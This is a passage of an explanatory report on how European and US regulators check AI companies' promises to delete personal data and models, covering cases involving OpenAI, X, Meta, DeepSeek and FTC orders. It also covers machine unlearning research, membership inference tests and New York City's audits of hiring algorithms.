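FRA did not count technologists, and there appears to be no recent EU-wide figure. In 2020 the browser company Brave found that only a few national authorities had more than ten technical specialists, though they may have hired more since. Total staff numbers don't measure technical capacity, because an authority needs engineers to test a model, however many lawyers it has. Three or four good engineers might be enough for one case.

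Authorities often learn about problems from journalists and campaigners. Ten authorities told Andrews (2025) how they follow the AI market, for *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*. An adviser at Lithuania's authority said it was not feasible to track every new product, and that her office relied partly on the news media, the public and other regulators.

### ChatGPT's return to Italy

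According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Italian authority (the Garante) also opened its inquiry into OpenAI after press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April.

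| What the Garante required | What OpenAI said it had done | What a user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how it uses people's data | Published a notice for users and non-users | Whether the notice is there |
| Let people object to training on their data | Added an online form | Whether the form works, but not whether their data stays out of training |
| Let people correct false statements about them, or have them erased | Offered erasure, and said correction was not yet technically possible | Whether ChatGPT repeats the statement |
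| Ask users their age | Asked for a date of birth and blocked children under 13 | Whether a child can get in with a false date |

The Garante let OpenAI meet two other conditions later: a proper age-verification system and a public information campaign. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* also describes OpenAI's changes as commitments, which included making its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find.

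When the Garante announced ChatGPT's return, it cited a letter in which OpenAI described its measures, but it did not mention an inspection. Officials could confirm most of the visible changes with a web browser. They could not yet have confirmed that OpenAI was honouring people's objections to training on their data, because the form for objecting was only days old. To check, they would have had to wait until OpenAI had trained its next model, then compare the training data with the list of people who had objected.

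Erasure is also hard to judge from outside, because the person concerned cannot tell whether a false statement has been removed from the model or only blocked by a filter. But OpenAI's admission that it could not correct errors was useful, because the Garante then knew not to accept a promise to correct them.

The suspension brought quick changes because OpenAI was shut out of a large market and so had a strong reason to satisfy the Garante. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that such regulatory pressure led to changes that AI companies would not have made voluntarily. But once the Garante lifted the order, it lost that leverage over promises OpenAI had yet to carry out.

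In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, had not properly informed people, had not notified the regulator of a March 2023 data breach and had no age verification. These findings mostly concerned how OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, rather than whether it had kept its April 2023 promises. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign, although its 2023 conditions had already included a campaign.

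The court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision on OpenAI on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (PPC Land, 2026) explains that the court ruled on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, while the Garante was still working on its decision. An authority can therefore spend more than a year examining a company's conduct and lose the case without a judge considering the evidence.

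### X's promise to delete Europeans' posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), the DPC claimed that X had refused to stop voluntarily or to postpone the next version of Grok. X denied breaking the GDPR.

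On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (Data Protection Commission, 2024). On 4 September, it gave the court a permanent undertaking to delete the data it had collected for Grok in that period and not to process it. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted the data. The DPC agreed to end the case, and Justice Leonie Reynolds struck it out without further order.

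There is no public sign that anyone checked the deletion. The Data Protection Commission (2024) welcomed the outcome in its announcement that day but did not mention an inspection, deletion records or an outside auditor. X could be punished for contempt if it broke its undertaking, but only if someone discovered the breach. Claimants in the Delhi cases could search YouTube for videos that Google had promised to remove, but X's users cannot search its training data. Because the judge struck out the case, X also had no later hearing at which it would have to prove what it had done.

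The DPC could have checked the deletion without new technology. It could have collected 300 public posts by Europeans from the relevant period and watched X's engineers search for them in every dataset that xAI used for Grok. Finding one post would have shown that the deletion was incomplete. If the posts were a random sample and none turned up, the DPC could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of such posts remained in the datasets searched. It would still have needed a complete list of those datasets and their backups.

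X also had to work out which posts the promise covered. The campaign group noyb asked how X could separate EU data from other data, according to Decision Marketing's *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*. An account's location may be out of date, and a European's post can remain as a quotation in an American's reply. The public reports of the undertaking do not explain how X dealt with these problems.

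The bigger gap was that X did not have to delete models already trained on the data, as RPC's *X suspends personal data training of AI chatbot Grok* points out. At the hearing on 8 August, Justice Reynolds had remarked that the data was already being used to train Grok. When the news site TechCrunch asked about this, the DPC said its more immediate concern was the processing of Europeans' data, and did not comment on what Grok had already learned. The Italian lawyer Marco Scialdone demanded in a separate complaint that X retrain or delete the model.

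In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok was lawful and transparent. The inquiry gives the DPC another chance to establish which data went into which model, this time without the few-week deadline of an urgent court case. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a second inquiry, into the sexualised images that Grok made of Europeans, including children. The 2024 undertaking offered no protection against those images because it covered only training data.

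### Meta's report on itself and DeepSeek's refusal

The DPC spent longer on Meta. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. By the time it went ahead in May 2025, it had added clearer notices, a better way to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

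The DPC then required Meta to report by October 2025 on how effective and appropriate these safeguards were. This was an improvement on X's undertaking, because Meta had a deadline and had to address whether its measures worked, not just whether they existed, but Meta was still assessing itself. The DPC could test the objection form and the output filters from ordinary accounts. To check that identifying details had been removed, it would need a sample of the training data from before and after the removal process. If Meta's report contained only summary percentages, the DPC would need to ask for the underlying tests before it could judge those figures.

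DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, made no promise to Italy. After its chatbot became popular in January 2025, consumer groups complained to the Italian and Belgian data protection authorities. Andrews reports that DeepSeek told the Italian authority, the Garante, that the GDPR did not apply to its chatbot. According to Garante Privacy (2026), the Garante responded by restricting the processing of Italian users' data by the two companies behind the service.

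The GDPR can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU, even if it has no office there. OpenAI's Irish company concentrated responsibility in Dublin, whereas DeepSeek had no EU representative or lead authority, so any national authority could act against it. But in practice, a company without European offices or staff is hard to inspect. South Korea's regulator had more leverage because DeepSeek had named a representative there and was willing to discuss changes.

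Italy's restriction kept DeepSeek largely out of the Italian market. Officials can check whether the app is available in Italy, but they cannot check what the companies in China do with the data they already hold. A ban therefore means the authority doesn't have to verify safeguards for future users, but it does little to protect people who have already used the service.

### What 764 organisations told their regulators

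Under the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data in certain circumstances. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities jointly examined how organisations handle these requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the authorities, published the results in *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). The review shows how authorities usually check a promise to delete data, though it was not specifically about AI.

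The data protection authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 answers to a shared questionnaire, more than half of them from public bodies such as local councils. Twenty-three authorities began with fact-finding, and nine opened or continued formal investigations. Those that chose formal investigations each audited between three and nine organisations. If all nine did so, they audited between 27 and 81 in total, or at most about a tenth of the organisations that answered.

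The review therefore relied largely on what organisations wrote about themselves. Some authorities asked for internal documents and compared them with the answers, but others did not. Finland, Latvia, Bulgaria and Malta let organisations answer anonymously. Anonymity may encourage honesty, but it prevents an authority from following up on a worrying answer.

Organisations with something to hide could also ignore the questionnaire when it was voluntary. Four of the authorities that contacted the most organisations had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, while other fact-finding authorities got answers from at least 60%. The EDPB lists possible reasons for the low rates, including fear of investigation and the lack of a procedure for erasure requests. Both would keep the least compliant organisations out of the results. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average", but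 the true level could well be lower.

The problems that the authorities found are nevertheless credible, because organisations had little reason to invent them:

- Seventeen authorities raised concerns about missing, incomplete or outdated procedures for erasure requests.
- Half were concerned about backups. Many organisations left them out by default, and some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one.
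- Some organisations closed a person's account but kept the data in their internal systems.
- Some claimed to have made data anonymous when they had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes.

The other recurring problems were poor staff training, too little information for the public, misuse of the legal exceptions, and confusion about how long to keep data.

A company could make any of these mistakes and still believe that it had deleted someone's data. A regulator should therefore ask about backups, internal copies and what the company means by "anonymous" before accepting that data has been deleted. X's lawyer told the Irish court that the data was gone, but the public accounts of the hearing cover none of these points.

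The review also describes better methods that some organisations use, such as software that automatically records each deletion, or fake erasure requests to check whether their own staff follow the procedure. An authority could similarly create fictional customers, ask the company to erase them, and then search its databases and backups for the names. This would take more work than a questionnaire, but an official with modest technical skills could do it. This test would not work for a model that had already learned from the data.

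### When a trained model counts as anonymous

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data still contains that data. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Personal information can remain in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

A company that has trained a model unlawfully has a strong incentive to call the model anonymous. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation and the company can generally keep using it, although the authority can still penalise the unlawful training. If the model is not anonymous, the authority may restrict its use or, where proportionate, order the company to erase it. The EDPB warns that a "mere assertion" of anonymity is not enough.

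A model counts as anonymous only if two probabilities are "insignificant" for every person whose data the company used in training: that somebody can extract the person's data directly from the model, and that a prompt will produce the data, whether or not the user was trying to get it. The authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of their cost, the time required and the available technology.

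An output filter makes queries less likely to reveal personal data, but it does not stop someone who holds the model's weights from extracting that data. Testing a model only through queries is therefore not enough to support a claim of anonymity, and the EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one available to the public.

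The EDPB suggests that authorities look for several kinds of evidence:

- how the company chose its data sources and filtered out personal data
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit the influence of any one person's data
- its risk assessments and any advice from its data protection officer
- internal or external audits, including reviews of the code
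- reports on attacks against the model, stating who carried them out, when, how and how thoroughly, along with the results

The attacks should include attempts to make the model repeat its training data, to reconstruct that data from the model, and to check whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The EDPB cautions that withstanding well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

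This list is useful to an authority with few engineers because it puts the burden of proof on the company. If the authority cannot confirm from the evidence that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. An official who can't test a model's resistance to attack can still notice that the company has no report of such a test.

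Judging a report that does exist is harder. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", and its list is neither compulsory nor exhaustive. Suppose a company picks 300 people at random from its training data, tries to extract information about each of them, and fails every time. By the usual formula, the same attacks could still succeed against up to about 1% of the people in the data, or 100,000 people if the data covers 10 million. The condition applies to every person in the data, so the company would have to show why the remaining risk is much lower than the test alone can establish. An authority needs someone who can follow that argument and spot a weak attack.

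### The EDPB's pool of outside experts

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) set up its Support Pool of Experts partly to address regulators' lack of technical capacity. The programme is meant to give authorities common tools and access to a wide range of specialists, according to Europrivacy. In 2025 it published results from seven projects and started nine more, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*. The publications listed in the EDPB's *GDPR enforcement* include a report on privacy risks in large language models and two sets of training material on AI, security and data protection.

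Officials can learn from these publications what to ask a company and how to recognise a poor answer. But outside contractors write the papers, which do not necessarily reflect the EDPB's views. A general report on language models also cannot show whether Meta's filters work or whether X deleted its data.

Shared software could help authorities that lack their own research teams. The European Data Protection Board has already released a free tool, developed through its Support Pool of Experts, that lets officials check which cookies and trackers a website uses. A similar tool for language models could run a standard set of extraction attacks and record the results, so that authorities could repeat the attacks after each update. Someone would have to keep adding new attacks, and an authority would still need the company's cooperation or a legal order to run those that require the model's weights.

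The pool can also lend experts to authorities, and the EDPB has published a report on how authorities used outside experts in 2024. Borrowing an expert could work well for a long inquiry such as the DPC's investigation of Grok's training, since a small authority does not need a specialist in extraction attacks all year. It is less suited to urgent cases. The court case over X's data lasted less than four weeks, and in that time the DPC would have had to find an expert, agree on the work and obtain access to xAI's systems. The DPC could have gained time by asking the judge to keep the case open until someone had checked the deletion.

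## Orders to delete data and the models trained on it

X promised the Irish High Court that it would delete Europeans' posts, but it could keep the models it had already trained on them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and privacy law, has ordered companies in several settlements to destroy the models too. The companies had to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement, but there is no public sign that anyone checked.

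### Facebook's certificates of deletion

Facebook had relied on written statements of this kind before, with poor results. In 2015 it learned that an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, had collected data on its users through a quiz app and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook removed the app and demanded certificates of deletion from everyone who had received the data. According to Facebook (2018), Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its former employee Christopher Wylie all certified that they had destroyed it. Wylie told American senators that Facebook's letter did not reach him until 2016, IT World Canada reports.

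Facebook did not follow up with an audit. In March 2018 the British broadcaster Channel 4 News obtained a cache of the data from a source at Cambridge Analytica, according to Business Insider. British lawmakers later published the certificates. The one signed by Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, has no date, so it is unclear whether he signed it before or after the scandal broke.

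Cambridge Analytica's lawyers told Facebook in September 2016 that all derived data was gone, but the company was still deleting models built from the data in April 2017, according to Engadget (2018). The company denied keeping a secret cache and said its continued search for derived data after the first wipe was a "lengthy process". If so, the lawyers may have believed their statement even though it was wrong.

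An outside audit of Facebook's privacy practices, which the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers conducted for the FTC, also found no problems. It covered the two years to February 2017, although Facebook already knew about the misuse (Ortutay, 2018, *Audit clears Facebook despite Cambridge Analytica leaks*). Facebook did not send its own auditors to Cambridge Analytica's offices until March 2018, and British authorities ordered them to leave (Fortune, 2018).

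### What the FTC ordered

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, according to Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024). FTC Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter argued that companies should not profit from data they collect illegally or from any algorithm they develop with it.

The order against Everalbum in May 2021 became the pattern for later ones. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent, and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric data, such as pictures of their faces. Everalbum also had to send the FTC a written statement, "sworn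 under penalty of perjury, confirming such deletion or destruction".

The settlement with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo, as quoted in Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022), used the same words about the statement. A court approved the settlement on 3 March 2022, according to the FTC. The order against the school platform Edmodo, attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), also used the same wording. The FTC's *Decision and Order* against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid halved the deadline.

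| Company | Models it had to destroy | Deadline for destruction and sworn statement |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Any built partly with Ever users' biometric data | 90 days |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Any built partly with children's data from a weight-loss app | 90 days |
| Edmodo (2023) | Any built partly with children's data collected without consent from a parent or school | 90 days |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Any derived from the photos and videos used for face recognition | 45 days |

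Perjury is a crime, so an executive has more reason to check a sworn statement to the FTC than Nix had to check a certificate for Facebook. But an honest executive can still overlook a copy, for example in backups, which many organisations in the European erasure review left out.

Rite Aid also had to identify any third parties, other than government bodies, that had received the images or models. It had to tell them to delete the material, ask for written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC. For these outside copies too, the FTC would receive only written assurances of deletion.

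### Whether anyone inspected the result

The outcome of the Everalbum order is partly public. The FTC agreed to publish the company's compliance report at the request of a privacy group, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* (2021). The company, by then renamed Paravision, signed the report on 5 May 2022. The report's only sentence on the deletion states that Paravision had sent the FTC the required sworn statements on time. The report does not give the number of models destroyed, explain how Paravision found them or mention an inspection. It includes about 30 forms in which employees acknowledge receiving the order, but not the sworn statements.

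FTC orders have probably led to the destruction of algorithms. Mintz takes the report as proof of this, but the report is evidence only that the company swore it had destroyed them.

The FTC had the power to investigate further by demanding records from Everalbum within ten days, interviewing employees who agreed to talk, and posing as a customer. It may have done some of this without announcing it. The order did not require an outside auditor.

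Edmodo had to give much more detail about its data than about its models. It had to report how many accounts it had contacted for consent and how many had agreed, refused or not replied, but it only had to confirm that it had destroyed the models. The FTC could have asked for a list with each model's name, its training data and the date of its destruction. A lawyer could have compared the list with the company's product history and asked about anything missing.

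By 2026 the FTC seemed less willing to order deletion. In March it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but does not require anyone to delete data or models. According to Law360, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open.

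Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April that it had deleted the data. It then told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. It had received the 3 million photos about 12 years earlier, so it had ample time to build new models on top of old ones.

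### Why deleting a file does not change the model

If you know the average height of 100 people and the height of one of them, you can remove that person from the average exactly. A neural network does not allow this. During training, software shows the model a small batch of examples, measures the model's error, and adjusts its parameters to reduce that error:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient(old parameters, batch)

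The gradient is the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the software moves the parameters the opposite way. The gradient depends on the parameters before the adjustment, and therefore on every earlier batch. A photo in batch 1,000 changes the parameters used for batch 1,001, and so affects every later adjustment. Subtracting the adjustment from batch 1,000 would leave those later effects in place.

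If a company deletes a photo from its disks after training a model on it, the model's parameters do not change. An inspector cannot search the model for the photo, because the model does not contain it as a file. What the model learned can also carry over to a new model if the company builds the new one from the old parameters or trains it on the old model's answers.

The FTC orders companies to destroy the whole model, so it does not have to measure how much the unlawful data influenced the model. It only has to establish which models the company built with the data and whether any copies survive. But the company also loses everything the model learned from lawful data, which may be excessive if only a few records in a million were unlawful. A regulator who wants to avoid this has three main alternatives.

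| Remedy | What it changes | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining without the data | All the parameters, which the company calculates afresh | Different answers to many prompts, but not which data the company used |
| Approximate machine unlearning | Existing parameters, which the company adjusts to suppress the data's influence | Missing or changed answers about the data, which may look the same as after retraining |
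| Output filter | Nothing inside the model | Refusals or missing answers, and sometimes the original information when a rewording gets past the filter |

Full retraining removes the influence of deleted data only if the company finds all of that data and does not start from the old parameters. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to retrain with less computation, by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. To remove a record, the company retrains only the model that used it. This works only if the company has organised its training this way from the start, and splitting the data can make the combined system less accurate.

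One common method of approximate unlearning makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted examples by reversing the usual training adjustment for them, while training normally on other data to preserve the model's general ability. The developer stops when the model performs badly on the unwanted examples and well on the other data, but the unwanted information may still be in the parameters.

### Whether unlearned knowledge returns

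Researchers can look for leftover knowledge in a model by training it a little more. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since the extra training had not included the answers, the information must have remained in the parameters.

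The knowledge can also return without anyone trying to recover it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of rounding a model's parameters, a routine way to save memory. Before rounding, models that had undergone unlearning while preserving their general usefulness retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to four bits, they retained 83%. Unlearning tends to change parameters only slightly, so many of them can round to the same values they would have without unlearning.

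Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight "unlearning" methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge from a language model with 8 billion parameters. They tried to recover the knowledge with five techniques that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model. Fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, each a single adjustment of the parameters.

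Models never trained on the material resist fine-tuning much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text. The two studies used different models and training settings, so their results don't show that filtering is 600 times as durable. In its own comparison, *Deep Ignorance* found filtering more than ten times as resistant as existing safeguards that developers add after training.

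It may be possible to get most of this benefit with less computing. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then partly scrambled a copy of it with random noise and trained the copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learned the visible behaviour but much less of the hidden knowledge. In experiments on language and arithmetic tasks, it matched the durability of a fully retrained model with 60–80% of the computing. These experiments were small compared with training a commercial chatbot.

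Most of these evaluations tested the removal of whole subjects or sets of facts, but a privacy order usually concerns particular people's records. A model may have seen each record only once, which makes any trace weaker and harder to detect. Still, the results are a good reason not to accept "we applied machine unlearning" as equivalent to deletion. They also suggest that a regulator should repeat its tests after the company compresses or retrains the model. The strictest tests involve further training, so the regulator needs the model's weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune it.

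### Membership inference

A membership inference test asks whether a model treats a particular record as familiar. Models usually predict text they trained on somewhat better than similar text they have never seen. A tester can use this difference in five steps:

1. Collect a sample of the records that the company says it has deleted.
2. Collect similar records that the company never had.
3. Give the model each record and measure how well it predicts it. For a language model, this means the probability it assigns to each successive word.
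4. Set a threshold that only 1% of the never-used records pass.
5. Count how many of the deleted records pass the same threshold.

If the model retains no trace of the deleted records, about 10 in 1,000 of them should pass the test. If 60 pass, the records probably still influence the model. A more careful tester also trains reference models without the records, to account for text that any model would predict easily, such as a common greeting.

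In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that a tester usually cannot find records that match the suspect ones in every respect except that the company never used them. Suppose a tester compared OkCupid profiles from 2014 with profiles written in 2026. The model might predict the older profiles more accurately because its training data included many other texts from 2014. The tester could not then reliably estimate how often the test wrongly indicates that a company used the suspect records.

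The signal is also weak in large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters and applied one of the most powerful known tests. Given one record used in training and one that was not, the test picked the training record less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

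A test this weak provides little evidence about one person's photo or post. It can be more useful for a whole dataset, because small differences add up over thousands of records. A regulator checking a deletion order usually wants to know about the dataset. But the test needs the model's word probabilities, which black-box access often doesn't provide.

### Planted marker records

Marker records solve the problem of finding a fair comparison, because the tester creates the records and decides their contents at random. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a company trains a chatbot on data it has promised to leave out:

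1. The tester invents 20 people and tosses a coin for each to decide a yes/no secret, such as whether the person owns a boat.
2. The tester gives a court or another neutral body a sealed list of the secrets, so that nobody can change them later.
3. The tester puts the 20 records into the data that the promise covers, and nowhere else.
4. When the company releases its next model, the tester asks it about each person and counts the correct answers.

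A model that never saw the records can only guess. It will get 10 right on average, and the chance of 16 or more is

[C(20,16) + C(20,17) + C(20,18) + C(20,19) + C(20,20)] / 2^20 = 6,196 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.006

where C(20,16) is the number of ways to choose 16 of the 20 records. A score of 16 is therefore strong evidence that the model learned from the markers. The tester can state the rate of false accusations without knowing anything about how the model works, because the coin tosses alone determine it.

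This approach also suits a face-recognition model. For each marker, the tester makes two similar pictures of an artificial face and tosses a coin to decide which one to upload. Later, the tester measures which picture the model's outputs more strongly suggest it was trained on.

A score near 10 is much weaker evidence. The model may have kept some of the secrets and guessed the rest:

| Secrets the model still has | Average score out of 20 | Chance of scoring 16 or more |
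|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 12 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 15 | 38% |
| 14 | 17 | 89% |

A model that kept half the secrets would therefore escape detection more often than not. Using more markers makes detection more likely. With 200 markers, the tester could set the threshold at 119 correct answers without increasing the risk of a false accusation. A model that kept a fifth of the secrets would then reach the threshold about 59% of the time, compared with 3.8% with only 20 markers.

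Even a very large test can miss what a model has learned. The model may have learned from real records that appeared many times but not from markers it saw once, or it may hold the secrets in a form that the tester's questions do not bring out. A dishonest company may also pass such tests without deleting anything. A high score shows that the model learned from the markers, but if somebody copied them to a public website, the company may have obtained them there.

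Markers must be in the data before training, so the FTC could not have added them once it discovered what Everalbum had done. Markers are better suited to promises about future models, such as OpenAI's promise to let Italians object to training on their data. Officials at the Italian authority could have opened accounts, typed marker records into ChatGPT, submitted the objection form and tested the next model for those records. This would have taken months but very little engineering.

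### What records of training would add

Good training records would let a regulator check what data a company had used to train a model without having to infer it from the model's behaviour. For each model, they would give the training dates, the earlier model it started from, and a list of the datasets with a hash of every file. Paravision swore that the technology it was selling in 2022 had not been trained on data from Ever. With such records, an FTC official could have traced each product to its datasets and checked whether it had started from a model that Paravision had to destroy.

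Hashes would also let a company keep evidence of what it had deleted without keeping the photos. An inspector could look for exact copies by comparing these hashes with hashes of the files in the company's remaining datasets.

The Everalbum order required the company to keep "all records necessary to demonstrate full compliance", but did not specify any records of training. A company could later disagree with the FTC about which records were necessary, or say truthfully that it had never made them. An order could avoid this by naming the records and requiring the company to create them before it trains a replacement model.

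The company writes these records itself, so they can be wrong. They are more convincing if the company gives hashes of them to an outside party during training, because it then cannot change the records later without detection. Cryptographic proofs can in principle tie a model more closely to its recorded data. If the company saved copies of the replacement model at intervals during training, an engineer can also check a sample of the training without such proofs. The engineer reruns the training from one saved copy to the next with the recorded data and checks whether the results match, allowing for small rounding differences. If they don't, the company has to explain what else went into the model.

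## New York City's audits of hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of each software tool that employers use to screen job applicants. Everalbum and the other companies in the FTC's deletion cases, by contrast, only had to vouch for their own compliance. The city passed the law in 2021 and has enforced it since 5 July 2023. It was one of the first laws to require a third-party audit of an AI tool.

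Such a law could suit a regulator without engineers, because auditors do the technical work and employers pay for it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, is a regulator of this kind. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it. The law has since had two separate problems. An audit can miss bias even if the employer follows every rule, and the department has rarely noticed possible violations.

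### Whom the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to choose people for jobs or promotions in the city. The tool must "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and DCWP defined this phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

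An employer that uses such a tool must have had it audited within the past year and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The company hires its own auditor, as under the EU's Digital Services Act.

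Most employers lease these tools from a vendor, but the law puts no duties on vendors. As a result, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see the tool's inner workings or training data. The city's rules don't specify what access an auditor needs or what evidence to collect. They also leave open whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out.

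### The impact ratio

The audit's central measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

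US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.6 must publish the figure but can keep using the tool. DCWP's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

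Other laws against discrimination still apply, so a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure as evidence. This gives an employer with a bad result a reason to hide it. If the city treats a missing summary as a single violation, the fine cannot exceed $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more.

The ratio also doesn't show how many people it is based on. It is 0.6 for a tool that selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, and for one that selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. If a tool treated both groups alike, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than one time in three with groups of 10, but less than one time in 100 with groups of 100.

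Many tools only score applicants, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. The employer could comply with the law by publishing only the 1.0.

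### Missing and pooled data

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

The auditor leaves these people out of the ratio, which can change it a great deal. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were women it selected, the women's rate would be 95 of 150, or 63%, higher than the men's 50%.

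Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of race and sex as the other applicants, the figure would fall to 28%. According to Morgan Lewis' *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Law* (2023), the summary must state how many people the auditor left out for this reason, so readers can at least see how large the gap is.

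Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures based on very few people, but it mostly affects Indigenous applicants. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, as the law firm Seyfarth explains, so anyone can calculate the ratio.

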